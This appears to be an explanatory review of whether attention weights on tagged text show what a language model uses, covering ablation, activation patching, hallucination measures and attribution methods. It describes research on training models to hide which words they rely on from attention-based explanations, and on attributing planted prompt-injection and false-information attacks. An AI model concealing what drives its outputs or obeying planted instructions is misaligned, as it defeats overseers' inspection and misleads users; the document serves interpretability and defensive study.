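# Does attention on tagged text show that a language model focuses on key facts and hallucinates less?

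## Attention weights, tagged text and hallucination

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text and writes by picking one piece at a time. Most large models today are transformers, whose central operation, attention, brings information from earlier in the text to the current position. Attention uses weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1, but these may not be a reliable record of which parts of the text the model focuses on.

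Hallucination usually means a statement that is false or that the source text does not support. Some prompts are meant to reduce it by having a model tag the key facts of a question before answering. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) introduced one such prompt, Highlighted Chain of Thought, in *HoT*. The model copies out the question with tags (paired labels in angle brackets) around its key facts, then reasons to an answer with matching tags. They found that the tags drew more attention than the facts inside them, and suggested that this may help a model focus on key facts and hallucinate less. Whether the finding supports that suggestion depends on what an attention weight is and what "hallucinate" means.

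### From tokens to attention weights

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a single tag may take up several. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a residual stream, in which every position in the text has its own vector and each layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it. The layer's attention block adds information from other positions, and its feed-forward block, a small network that handles one position at a time, adds the result of further computation. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

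An attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own pattern of weights. To update the token at position *i*, a head computes a query vector from that token, and a key vector and a value vector from every token up to and including it. The query encodes what would be relevant at position *i*, and the key encodes what a token has to offer. The better a query and a key match, the larger the weight:

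$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight on token *j* when the head updates token *i*, and *d* is the number of entries in a query or key. The exponentials in this softmax function make every weight positive, and the denominator makes the weights add up to 1, even if nothing in the text is relevant. In that case, the weight often goes to an attention sink, a token that draws much attention whatever its meaning.

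The head's output is then a sum over the same tokens,

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector of token *j* after the head's learned transformations. That output goes into the residual stream at position *i*. So two things determine what a token contributes, its weight and its value vector, and a picture of attention weights shows only one of them.

A token can get most of a head's attention and still add little to its output. Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to a tag token whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 to a number in the tagged fact, whose value vector has length 5. The remaining 0.2 goes to tokens with value vectors close to zero. The tag adds a vector of length 0.07 to the output, and the number adds one of length 0.5, about seven times as much. A heat map of the attention weights would still highlight the tag and barely show the number.

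*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured attention weights and the lengths of the vectors they multiply in BERT, an early transformer. Separator tokens drew very large weights but contributed little, because their vectors tended to be short when their weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens. A tag looks more like a separator than like an ordinary word, so a large weight on a tag may not mean that the tag contributes much. This result may not apply to chatbots, though, because BERT reads text in both directions and does not write it the way they do. Vector length is also an incomplete measure of contribution, since two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel each other.

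Both sums above stop at position *i*. This restriction, called the causal mask, means that a token takes in information only from itself and earlier tokens. A closing tag can therefore hold information about the fact before it, but an opening tag cannot hold information from the fact after it unless that fact also appeared earlier in the prompt.

A high attention weight also doesn't show which information a head read from a position, because the residual stream there may hold information about other words. *Sightline* (2026) notes that attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information between positions (some hybrid models have other layers that do it too). But it does so at every layer, and *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) points out that heads can recover information many layers after an earlier component wrote it at a position. By a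 late layer, the vector at the word "apples" may hold the number before it and the name of the apples' owner, so a head with a high weight there may be reading either of those rather than the word itself.

### Attention mass and attention entropy

Each attention head produces one row of weights for each position it updates. BERT's base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces more than 17,000 rows for a text of 122 tokens, the average length in the data that Kobayashi and colleagues used. Measuring how much attention a tagged span gets requires reducing these rows to a few numbers.

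Attention mass is the sum of the attention weights on a span, over some stated set of heads, layers and reading positions (the positions that the heads are updating). The stated set matters a good deal. Nguyen and colleagues define their score on the final layer only. For a span *S* and *H* heads, it is

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}\sum_{i} a^{h}_{i,j}$$

They add up the attention each token receives from all reading positions, take the mean over the span's tokens, and average over heads. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) instead sums over the span's tokens, averages over the tokens of the model's answer, and keeps every head in every layer separate.

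Either the sum or the mean per token can be a reasonable measure of a span's attention, but the two can rank the same spans differently. In an invented example, a fact has ten tokens with a weight of 0.02 each, and a tag has two tokens with 0.06 each. The fact gets more attention by the sum, 0.20 against 0.12, but the tag gets three times as much by the mean.

Summing attention over all reading positions favors early tokens, because the causal mask lets more positions attend to them than to late ones. If every position in a 100-token text spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see, the first token receives a total of about 5.2 and the fifty-first about 0.7, even though no position prefers either. Comparing attention to the same fact in two places is therefore fair only if the comparison corrects for this or counts only the reading positions in the answer, which all come after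 both places.

Averaging over heads can also hide differences between them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, a report of a football game and a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. As the model answered, one head in layer 19 put high weights on the three field goal distances in the passage, while heads in layers 6 and 25 put high weights on seemingly unrelated parts. An average over the three heads would obscure the first head's focus on the distances.

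Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention, whatever it lands on:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of attention on token *j*. If a head divides its attention evenly over four tokens, the entropy is 1.39 (with natural logarithms). With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 it drops to 0.94, and with everything on one token it is 0. The 0.94 stays the same whether the 0.7 sits on the key fact or on a comma. Low entropy means concentrated attention, then, and it takes some other measure to find out where.

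### Causal influence

Attention weights describe a step inside the computation, whereas causal influence is how much the output changes when someone alters a token or the attention to that token. Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that an observed attention pattern is only correlational evidence, and that only an intervention can show whether the pattern drives the output or merely accompanies it.

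The most direct intervention is ablation, which means removing or masking something and measuring how the output changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete a piece of the input and measure how far the log-probability of the model's original answer falls. If deleting a sentence lowers the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the log-probability falls by 1.39. No change means the sentence had no measurable influence on that answer. Researchers can also ablate parts of the model, such as by replacing an attention head's output with zeros, with its average over many texts, or with its output on another text. Zeros are the simplest choice, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that they typically put a network in a state outside its normal range. Some of the damage may then come from that unusual state rather than from the loss of the head.

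The invented head above shows how much the method of ablation can matter. Setting the tag's value vector to zero, with the weights unchanged, removes a vector of length only 0.07 from the output. If the tag is instead deleted from the text and the other match scores stay the same, the softmax formula spreads the tag's weight of 0.7 over the remaining tokens in proportion to their existing weights. The weight on the number rises from 0.1 to 0.33, and its contribution more than triples, from 0.5 to about 1.67. So the tag carries almost no information but has a real causal influence, because its large weight reduces the number's contribution, which is close to the opposite of focusing the model on the fact.

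Activation patching is more selective than deleting an internal state, because it replaces the state with the corresponding one from another run. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal states. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one state with its saved counterpart, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are in English and ask for a place, so a shift points to the part of the model that handles the landmark. The same design would suit tagged text. An experimenter could give a model two versions of a problem, one with five apples and one with nine, and copy the state at the closing tag from the nine-apple run into the five-apple run. If the answer moves towards the one for nine apples, the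 state at the tag carried the number and the model used it.

Interventions such as patching are better evidence than attention maps, but their results depend on how the experiment is done. Copying a state from a good run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted state into a good run tests whether the original was necessary. A component can pass one test and fail the other, especially if other components can do the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones, and cite a finding that the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A small effect from disabling a head is therefore weak evidence that the head has no role. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that the choice of metric and corruption method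 could change the result.

### What counts as a hallucination

"Hallucinates less" can mean several different things, which an imaginary example can distinguish. A leaflet gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, but the true year is 1931. A user asks a model which year the leaflet gives.

If the model answers "1932", the answer is correct and the leaflet supports it, but it is false as a claim about the world. If the model answers "1931", the answer is wrong and the leaflet does not support it, although the bridge did open in that year. If it answers "1932" and adds that the bridge has four arches, which is true but not in the leaflet, the answer is correct but includes an unsupported statement. If it answers "1931" all twenty times, its answers are consistent but wrong.

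*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness, which is consistency with a given source even if the source is wrong, from factuality, which is agreement with the real world regardless of the source. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which the supplied text does not support, from extrinsic ones, which are not supported by the knowledge the model should have learned in training. For tagged text, the natural question is how far an answer is based on the text in the prompt, which is its faithfulness, or grounding.

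Unlike the other measures, variation between samples involves no comparison with a source or with the world. It is still often used as a proxy for hallucination, on the theory that made-up answers vary more than answers based on facts the model has learned. The theory is only partly right, because models also repeat some errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning of the answers varies, could detect errors that four models repeated in all of 15 extra samples. The test used AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random error above a random correct answer, where 0.5 is guessing. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated errors.

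Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 measures of uncertainty on three small and fairly old models. Many of these measures rely on variation between samples. The 46 measures were weakest at predicting whether a response was faithful to a supplied text. For one model, the length of the response predicted unsupported statements better than any of them.

Nguyen and colleagues report accuracy and two measures of hallucination. The first, SelfCheckGPT, checks how well samples agree with each other. The second is the share of responses in which a judge model finds at least one hallucinated passage. On arithmetic problems, the judge looks for errors of calculation and logic, which not everyone would call hallucinations. With the same model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, tagging lowered the SelfCheckGPT score from 44.60 to 36.18 but left the judge's rate unchanged at 14.5%. Tagging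 therefore clearly reduced hallucination by the first measure but had no effect by the second.

### The links in the argument

The argument that attention on tagged text leads to fewer hallucinations depends on three claims: that tags change where the model attends, that the model uses the facts it attends to, and that using the key facts reduces errors.

Researchers can measure whether tags change attention, but they must choose which heads, layers and reading positions to examine. They must also decide how to treat the tag tokens, because attention on a tag counts as attention on the fact only if the tag's position encodes the fact. Testing whether the model uses what it attends to requires an intervention such as ablation or patching, not more attention maps. Even if tags increase attention to the facts and the model uses them, it may not make fewer errors. It can take both numbers from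 a question and multiply them wrongly. If a leaflet contains an error about a bridge, a model that relies more on the leaflet will be more faithful to it but more often wrong about the bridge. Higher accuracy would not show that attention on the tags was the cause either, because tagging could help in other ways, such as by making the model repeat the question.

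## The view that attention weights do not show what a model uses

Skeptics argue that a large attention weight on a word is weak evidence that the word affected the output. Much of their case dates from 2019, when several groups changed a model's attention weights or its input and measured the effect. They mostly studied small classifiers, which sort a text into one of a few categories. A typical classifier was a recurrent network, which reads the text word by word and updates a running state. An attention layer then multiplied the state at each word by that word's weight and added up the results, and the model used the total to choose a category.

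### Weak agreement and interchangeable weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested this on tasks such as judging whether a movie review is positive, recognizing diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, and answering questions about news articles.

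They measured a word's importance in two ways. The gradient is how fast the output changes when the word's input changes slightly, and the leave-one-out score is how much the output changes when they delete the word. They ranked the words by each measure and used Kendall's tau to compare each ranking with the ranking by attention. Tau is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way, and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs.

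For recurrent networks, the average tau between attention and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49, depending on the task and the category. It was about 0.35 for single sentences from movie reviews, so the rankings agreed on roughly two-thirds of the pairs. Leave-one-out scores gave similar results. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, although Jain and Wallace did not treat either as the true measure of importance.

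"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether different weights change the prediction, first by shuffling the weights among the words. One review called a film a waste of time, and the model, which put a high weight on "waste", gave it a score of 0.01, which is clearly negative. Shuffling the weights changed that score by a median of only 0.006. A second test searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that kept the prediction within 0.01 of the original. For the same review, it found weights that favored "was" over "waste" and still gave a score of 0.01. The search often found very different weights for other texts too.

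Changing the weights did change the prediction, however, when the model had judged that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words in those summaries were nearly conclusive. A number in an arithmetic problem is more like those words than like an adjective in a long review, because usually nothing else in the problem can replace it. So attention on key facts may be harder to rearrange without changing the answer than most of these results suggest.

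### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the model's computed weights only by setting some to zero and scaling up the rest to add up to 1. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, choosing from five or ten categories. In the main model, the final attention layer assigned weights to whole sentences.

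Serrano and Smith report that removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the model's decision in 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, while removing a random sentence changed it in 2% to 5%. The most attended sentence therefore mattered more than average, but the model usually reached the same decision without it. One likely reason is that several sentences in a text can each be enough to identify its topic, as in a question about sports. Serrano and Smith were still surprised, because most of the texts had about ten sentences or fewer.

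Serrano and Smith also removed items one by one until the model's decision changed, in order of either attention or the gradient with respect to the attention weights (not the words). In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Repetition in the text can't easily explain this, since it should slow down both orders. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, which is a weaker claim than the one suggested by the title of Jain and Wallace's paper.

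### The reply: what counts as a fair test

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace had found but objected to their experiments with alternative weights. An attention layer computes its weights from the text, and training shapes that layer together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had disconnected the weights from the layer and chosen new ones separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce those weights.

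The search also had a lot of freedom, because an average IMDB review in the data had 179 tokens and the model combined them into a single score. Suppose "waste" and "boring" both push the score down by the same amount. Moving a weight of 0.7 from one to the other leaves the score unchanged, but that doesn't show that the model ignored "waste". Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish *an* explanation from *the* explanation, since finding a second set of weights that gives the same score does not make the first set false.

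Some of the tasks were also poor tests because the learned attention weights barely improved the models' results. On two news datasets, replacing them with equal weights lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by less than 0.01. One was the dataset of hockey and baseball posts, where Jain and Wallace had found a tau of only 0.07 for one category, but a low correlation is weak evidence if the weights hardly affect the result.

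As a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to make the same predictions as the first while keeping its attention weights as different as possible across the whole dataset. This was harder than choosing weights for one text at a time, but it often worked. On IMDB, one such model had an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.615 on a measure that cannot exceed 0.69.

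They then gave both sets of weights to a simpler model that processed each word without seeing its neighbors. On IMDB, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the second model's weights. So the original weights contained information about which words were useful for the task. Compared with the original weights, the second model's weights did much worse on three of the four tasks and equally well on the other.

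Whether this defense of attention succeeds depends on the kind of explanation required. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. They find that attention could still be a plausible explanation, but they warn against treating it as the one faithful explanation. The argument about tagged text depends on a faithful explanation, so a heat map that only looks sensible does not support it.

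### Models that hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. They added a penalty to the training objective,

$$-\lambda \log(1 - m)$$

where *m* is the attention mass on the chosen words and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. At a mass of 0.9 the penalty is 2.3*λ*, and at 0.01 it is only 0.01*λ*, so training pushes attention away from those words.

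In one task, a model had to label biographies as male or female based only on their pronouns. BERT, an early transformer, labeled every test biography correctly with the pronouns present, but only 72.8% without them. After training with the penalty, it was still right 99.9% of the time, while the largest attention mass on the pronouns in any measured head fell from 99.7% to less than 0.001%. BERT could not have done so well without the pronouns, but someone who looked only at the weights would conclude that it ignored them.

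The method also worked on tasks where the model generates text. When a recurrent model had to write a sequence in reverse, the attention on the correct input word fell from 94.1% to 0.01%, but accuracy was still 99.8%. In English-to-German translation, cutting the attention on the matching words from 20.6% to 7.0% lowered the quality score only from 24.4 to 23.7, though a stronger penalty lowered it further.

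This proves that attention weights can be badly misleading, but not that they usually are. Ordinary training doesn't penalize a model for attending to the words that matter, but it doesn't reward accurate attention maps either, so a model may learn misleading weights without anyone intending it. Bastings and Filippova raised a more practical objection in 2020. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, they questioned why researchers care whether attention is faithful when other measures of importance already exist.

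### What carries over to current models

Most of these experiments used models with one attention layer and a few possible answers. A chatbot has many layers, each with many heads, and assigns a probability to every token in a large vocabulary. Serrano and Smith themselves warned that models with several heads might behave differently. They also warned that checking whether a model's decision changes is too crude a test for language models, because almost any intervention might change the next word.

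The finding that very different weights give the same output probably carries over least well. It is easy to keep one score fixed while rearranging 179 weights, but much harder to keep thousands of probabilities fixed. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that even in Jain and Wallace's data, shuffling the weights had a larger effect on the most open-ended task, answering questions about news articles. More recent studies of transformers support the broader finding that a weight is an unreliable guide to influence, although the two described below did not test chatbots.

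Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a two-layer transformer with about 500,000 parameters on a problem in number theory. The model had to decide from 128 numbers computed from an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation, whether the curve's rank was 0 or 1. The rank determines whether the equation has finitely or infinitely many rational solutions. The model was right about 99% of the time.

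Konda then patched activations in 200 pairs of curves, copying the state at one position from a rank 0 run into a rank 1 run. Position 31 had the largest effect, closing 3.4% of the gap between the two outputs, but it received less than 0.01 of the attention in the one head whose weights Konda lists. Position 11 received the most attention of any position listed, 0.101, but its effect was below 1%. The weights did agree roughly with the patching results, in that nearly all the heads in the first layer favored prime-numbered positions and seven of the ten positions with the largest effects were prime.

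The mismatch between attention and influence is weaker evidence than it looks. The model has eight heads, and one of the others may have attended to position 31. Some head must have passed on information from that position, because the model makes its decision at a separate token that receives information about the curve only through attention. The patching results also fit poorly with another of Konda's findings. Three of the five neurons that best detect rank 0 closely follow a classical formula, and by that formula position 11 should matter at least as much as position 31. Some of the mismatch may be noise in the patching.

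*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) studied routing between layers, not attention between tokens. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model it tested, each attention or feed-forward block reads a mix of earlier states with weights that add up to 1, while a standard residual stream uses a plain sum. Javadov gave the model 200 simple questions, such as which word a short list pairs with the name "Alice", then blocked one source of information at a time, scaled up the remaining weights, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell.

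| Source of information | Weight in attention blocks | Cost of removal | Weight in feed-forward blocks | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original token vectors | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.228 | 6.382 |
| Older groups of layers | 0.368 | 1.885 | 0.083 | −0.193 |
| Last completed group of layers | 0.099 | 0.016 | 0.085 | 0.064 |
| Current group of layers | 0.338 | 2.444 | 0.603 | 1.254 |

A source's weight did not predict how much harm removing it did. In the feed-forward blocks, the original token vectors had less than half the weight of the current group of layers, but removing them did about five times as much harm. In the attention blocks, the same vectors had almost a fifth of the weight, but removing them did little harm. Still, the two sources with the most weight in each kind of block were also the two whose removal did the most harm. The weights are averages over all the layers,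 which may explain part of the mismatch, since nearly all the effect of the original vectors came from the first third. The model answered only 54% of the four-choice questions correctly, so it may not be typical of more capable models.

### Why weights and influence differ

A weight can be a poor guide to influence because value vectors differ in length and direction, which is why separator tokens in BERT could receive a lot of attention and contribute little. Pruthi and colleagues saw the reverse in their simplest model, which had no way to move information between words before the attention layer. When the penalty reduced attention on pronouns, the vectors for those pronouns grew much longer and made up for the lost attention. The evidence for this explanation is direct. A partial remedy would be to measure the weighted vectors instead of the weights alone.

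The best-supported explanation for the 2019 results is that information had already moved between positions before the attention layer read them. The gradient makes the difference clear. Jain and Wallace's classifiers computed a score

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_s \alpha_s h_s\Big)$$

where $\alpha_s$ is the attention weight at position *s*, $h_s$ is the state there, $\theta$ is a set of learned numbers and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. They held the weights fixed when they computed gradients. If each state depends only on its own word, the gradient for word *t* is

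$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} = \sigma' \, \alpha_t \, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

so it is proportional to that word's attention weight. In a recurrent network, word *t* affects the states at other positions as well, and the gradient becomes a sum over all of them:

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} = \sigma' \sum_s \alpha_s \, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

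A word can then have a large influence through its neighbors even if its own weight is zero.

Attention matches other measures of a word's importance more closely in models that don't mix information between words. In such models, Jain and Wallace found an average tau of 0.50 to 0.79 between attention and gradients, at least 0.2 higher on every task than for the recurrent network. The formula guarantees some of that agreement, but Serrano and Smith found something similar by removing items. Without mixing, attention was about as good as gradients at finding the items that changed a decision, and sometimes better. Pruthi and colleagues tested the idea most directly, by setting the attention on pronouns to zero after training. Their recurrent model still labeled over 99% of biographies correctly, while the model without mixing fell to about 50%.

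Transformers move information between positions in every layer, so they should have the same problem, probably in a stronger form. Nguyen and colleagues measured attention only in the final layer, after earlier layers had already moved information around, so low attention on a fact there would not show that the fact went unused.

Another plausible explanation is that other parts of the model compensate for what is removed, but these studies support it less directly. Kadem and Zheng describe earlier experiments in which researchers removed most of a transformer's heads without a catastrophic loss of performance. Such redundancy could explain why a highly attended item seems not to matter when removed, but not why an item with little attention has a large effect. Serrano and Smith did not test whether other sentences took over from the ones they removed, and Javadov acknowledges that other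 pathways may have substituted for the ones he blocked.

Tagged prompts make compensation especially likely. Because the model copies out the question, each key fact appears at least twice. If an experimenter deletes the tagged copy and the answer stays the same, the model may have read the fact from the original question. A fair test would remove or change every copy.

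## The view that some attention heads do show what a model uses

Attention can be informative in some heads even if it is a poor guide on average. Several researchers therefore look for particular heads, or a weighting of all the heads, that tracks what the model uses, rather than asking whether attention as a whole explains an answer. To succeed, they need a measure of influence that doesn't itself come from attention.

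### Removing text as the yardstick

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, supplied such a measure. Their method splits the text in a prompt into sentences and deletes a random selection of them, each with a probability of one half. It then records how likely the model still is to give its original answer. After 32 rounds of this, it fits a linear model to the results:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

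Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence *i* was kept and 0 if it was deleted, $p(v)$ is the probability of the original answer, *b* is a constant, and $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The left side is the log-odds of the answer, which suits a linear model better than a probability because it has no upper or lower limit. If deleting a sentence lowers the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the log-odds fall by 2.77, so the sentence should score about 2.77.

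Thirty-two rounds can be enough even for a text of 98 sentences, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences and the fitting procedure, LASSO, tends to set most scores to zero.

The ContextCite experiments also tested a score that takes much less compute, the attention mass on each sentence averaged over every head and layer. This average came close to ContextCite at identifying the sentences that mattered with Llama-3-8B, but did badly with Phi-3-mini. Someone who looks only at an averaged heat map can't tell which case applies.

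Deleting text also has limitations, two of which matter for tagged prompts. If several sentences contain the same information, deleting one may change nothing, and the linear model fails. Deletion can also miss indirect influence. If a text gives a man's year of birth and the model writes that he was born in 1990 and is 34 years old, deleting the source sentence may not change the age, because the model can work it out from the year it has just written. Highlighted Chain of Thought creates both problems because the model first copies the facts and then reasons from its own copy.

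### Learning how much to rely on each head

Running a model 32 extra times for every answer is expensive. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried to predict the results of those runs from attention weights. Their method, AT2, gives every head a single coefficient and scores a piece of text by

$$s_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(i)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention mass that head *h* in layer *ℓ* puts on piece *i*, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is that head's coefficient.

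All the coefficients start equal, so before training, AT2 is the plain average. The model then answers 2,000 training prompts. For each answer, the experimenters hide random parts of the input 32 times by blocking all attention to them, and each time they record the log-odds of the answer. Training adjusts the coefficients so that the summed scores of the visible parts correlate as closely as possible with those log-odds. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. Scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

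The coefficients can reverse the ranking that a plain average gives. In a hypothetical case with two heads, the first puts 0.6 of its attention on a fact and 0.1 on a tag, and the second puts 0.1 on the fact and 0.8 on the tag. The plain average is higher for the tag (0.45) than for the fact (0.35). If training gives the first head a coefficient of 2 and the second 0.1, the weighted sum is higher for the fact (1.21) than for the tag (0.28).

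Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores in two ways on prompts not used to train AT2. First, they deleted the five highest-scoring pieces of text and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. Second, they made many random deletions and computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. This correlation is called the linear datamodeling score, and a perfect method would score 1. AT2 beat both the plain average and a gradient method on both measures. It roughly matched direct ablation with many runs per answer, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average was again poor. It also worked when the text to be scored was a reasoning model's own chain of thought.

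This is good evidence that attention weights contain usable information about influence. But finding out which heads to read took tens of thousands of ablations, so the result doesn't show that anyone can see that information in a heat map.

### Why the plain average fails

Other repairs besides choosing heads are possible. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that try to control a model's answer by planting text in the documents it reads. They planted the texts themselves, so they knew which ones a good method should find.

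Wang and colleagues saw two faults in the plain average. First, most of the attention on a passage goes to a few tokens, often punctuation such as periods, and the weights on the remaining tokens are mostly noise. They suspect that models collect information about a sentence at those few tokens. Second, passages that support the same answer split the attention among them. If *m* tokens have identical keys, a head gives them equal weights, so none can get more than 1/*m*. When they planted more texts while keeping the total length constant, the largest weight on any planted token fell.

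AttnTrace deals with the noise by averaging attention over only the five most attended tokens in each passage. To reduce the competition, it shows the model a random 40% of the passages, repeats this 30 times, and averages the scores. Each method picked five passages, and the table shows the share of them that were planted. For each kind of attack, it gives the range over three datasets. The model was Llama-3.1-8B.

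| Method | Planted instructions | Planted false information |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of attention | 0.72–0.81 | 0.75–0.87 |
| AT2 | 0.86–0.95 | 0.60–0.66 |
| ContextCite | 0.72–0.90 | 0.74–0.83 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 0.89–0.96 |

Most of the passages that AttnTrace picked mattered. In one test, removing them cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 1%. But AttnTrace still averages over all heads, so much of the plain average's weakness must come from which tokens it counts rather than which heads.

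AT2's results are less reassuring, because it beat the plain average at finding instructions but did worse on false information. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations: the important heads differ between tasks, and competing passages dilute attention. Dilution probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the plain average was tested with the same competing passages and did better.

Deleting one passage at a time worked poorly on false information, and only 24% to 34% of its picks were correct. Each planted text could produce the false answer on its own, so removing one often made little difference. The test could fail in the same way when a fact appears alongside its tagged copy, and the two may also split the model's attention.

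### Heads that copy from the text

A researcher can also look for heads that do a recognizable job, instead of learning a coefficient for every head. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. One such sentence recommended a sandwich in a certain park as the best way to enjoy San Francisco. A head counted as copying a token if its largest attention weight fell on that token in the hidden sentence as the model wrote the same token. Its retrieval score was the share of the sentence's tokens it copied, averaged over about 600 tests.

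Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a "retrieval head", and in most models about half or more scored zero. Masking the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's test score to below 50 points, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. With its retrieval heads masked, a model still wrote fluently but made up an answer. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered Mistral-7B's F1 score by up to 23.1%, while masking other heads had no significant effect.

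The result closest to tagged prompts comes from reasoning problems, including school mathematics. Masking retrieval heads made Mistral-7B perform worse when it wrote out its reasoning but hardly affected it when it answered immediately. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep referring back to the question as it reasons. However, attention from these heads did not guarantee a correct answer. Some errors in the unmasked models came from retrieval heads that were active but attended to the wrong passage.

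Later work suggests that the set of retrieval heads is less fixed than it seemed. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying test separately to each token a model wrote. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were copying at a typical step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads did so at least once. Masking the heads active at each step harmed performance more than masking the same number from a fixed list of the best retrieval heads. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero as the number of masked heads rose to 20, even when some heads from the fixed list took over.

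Lin and colleagues also argue that even a longer fixed list would miss the active heads. They measured overlap as the number of heads that were both active and on the list, divided by the number that were either. It fell from 0.35 for a list of 20 heads to 0.12 for a list of 100. But with only 13 active heads, the highest possible overlap for a list of 100 is 0.13. So the longer list seems to include nearly all of the active heads, and the difficulty is knowing which ones matter for a given token.

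*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the copying test can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, as when a model paraphrases. If a model reads "a dozen" and writes "12", the test would not count that as copying.

Models also differ in how much their retrieval depends on a few heads. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, trained models to prefer their normal responses to ones they had written with their retrieval heads masked. At the greatest length in a long-text benchmark, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 46.40 to 48.68, compared with 47.04 when the less-preferred responses were written with random heads masked. Qwen3-8B gained less, rising from 44.73 to 45.62, and did slightly better with random masking, at 45.86. They found larger gains in models where fewer heads do the retrieving.

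### Heads that narrow onto reasoning steps

The evidence is weaker for heads chosen only for the shape of their attention. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote to hard mathematics problems. They measured how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They then used kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a few extreme values, to pick out "receiver heads" that give a few sentences far more attention than the rest.

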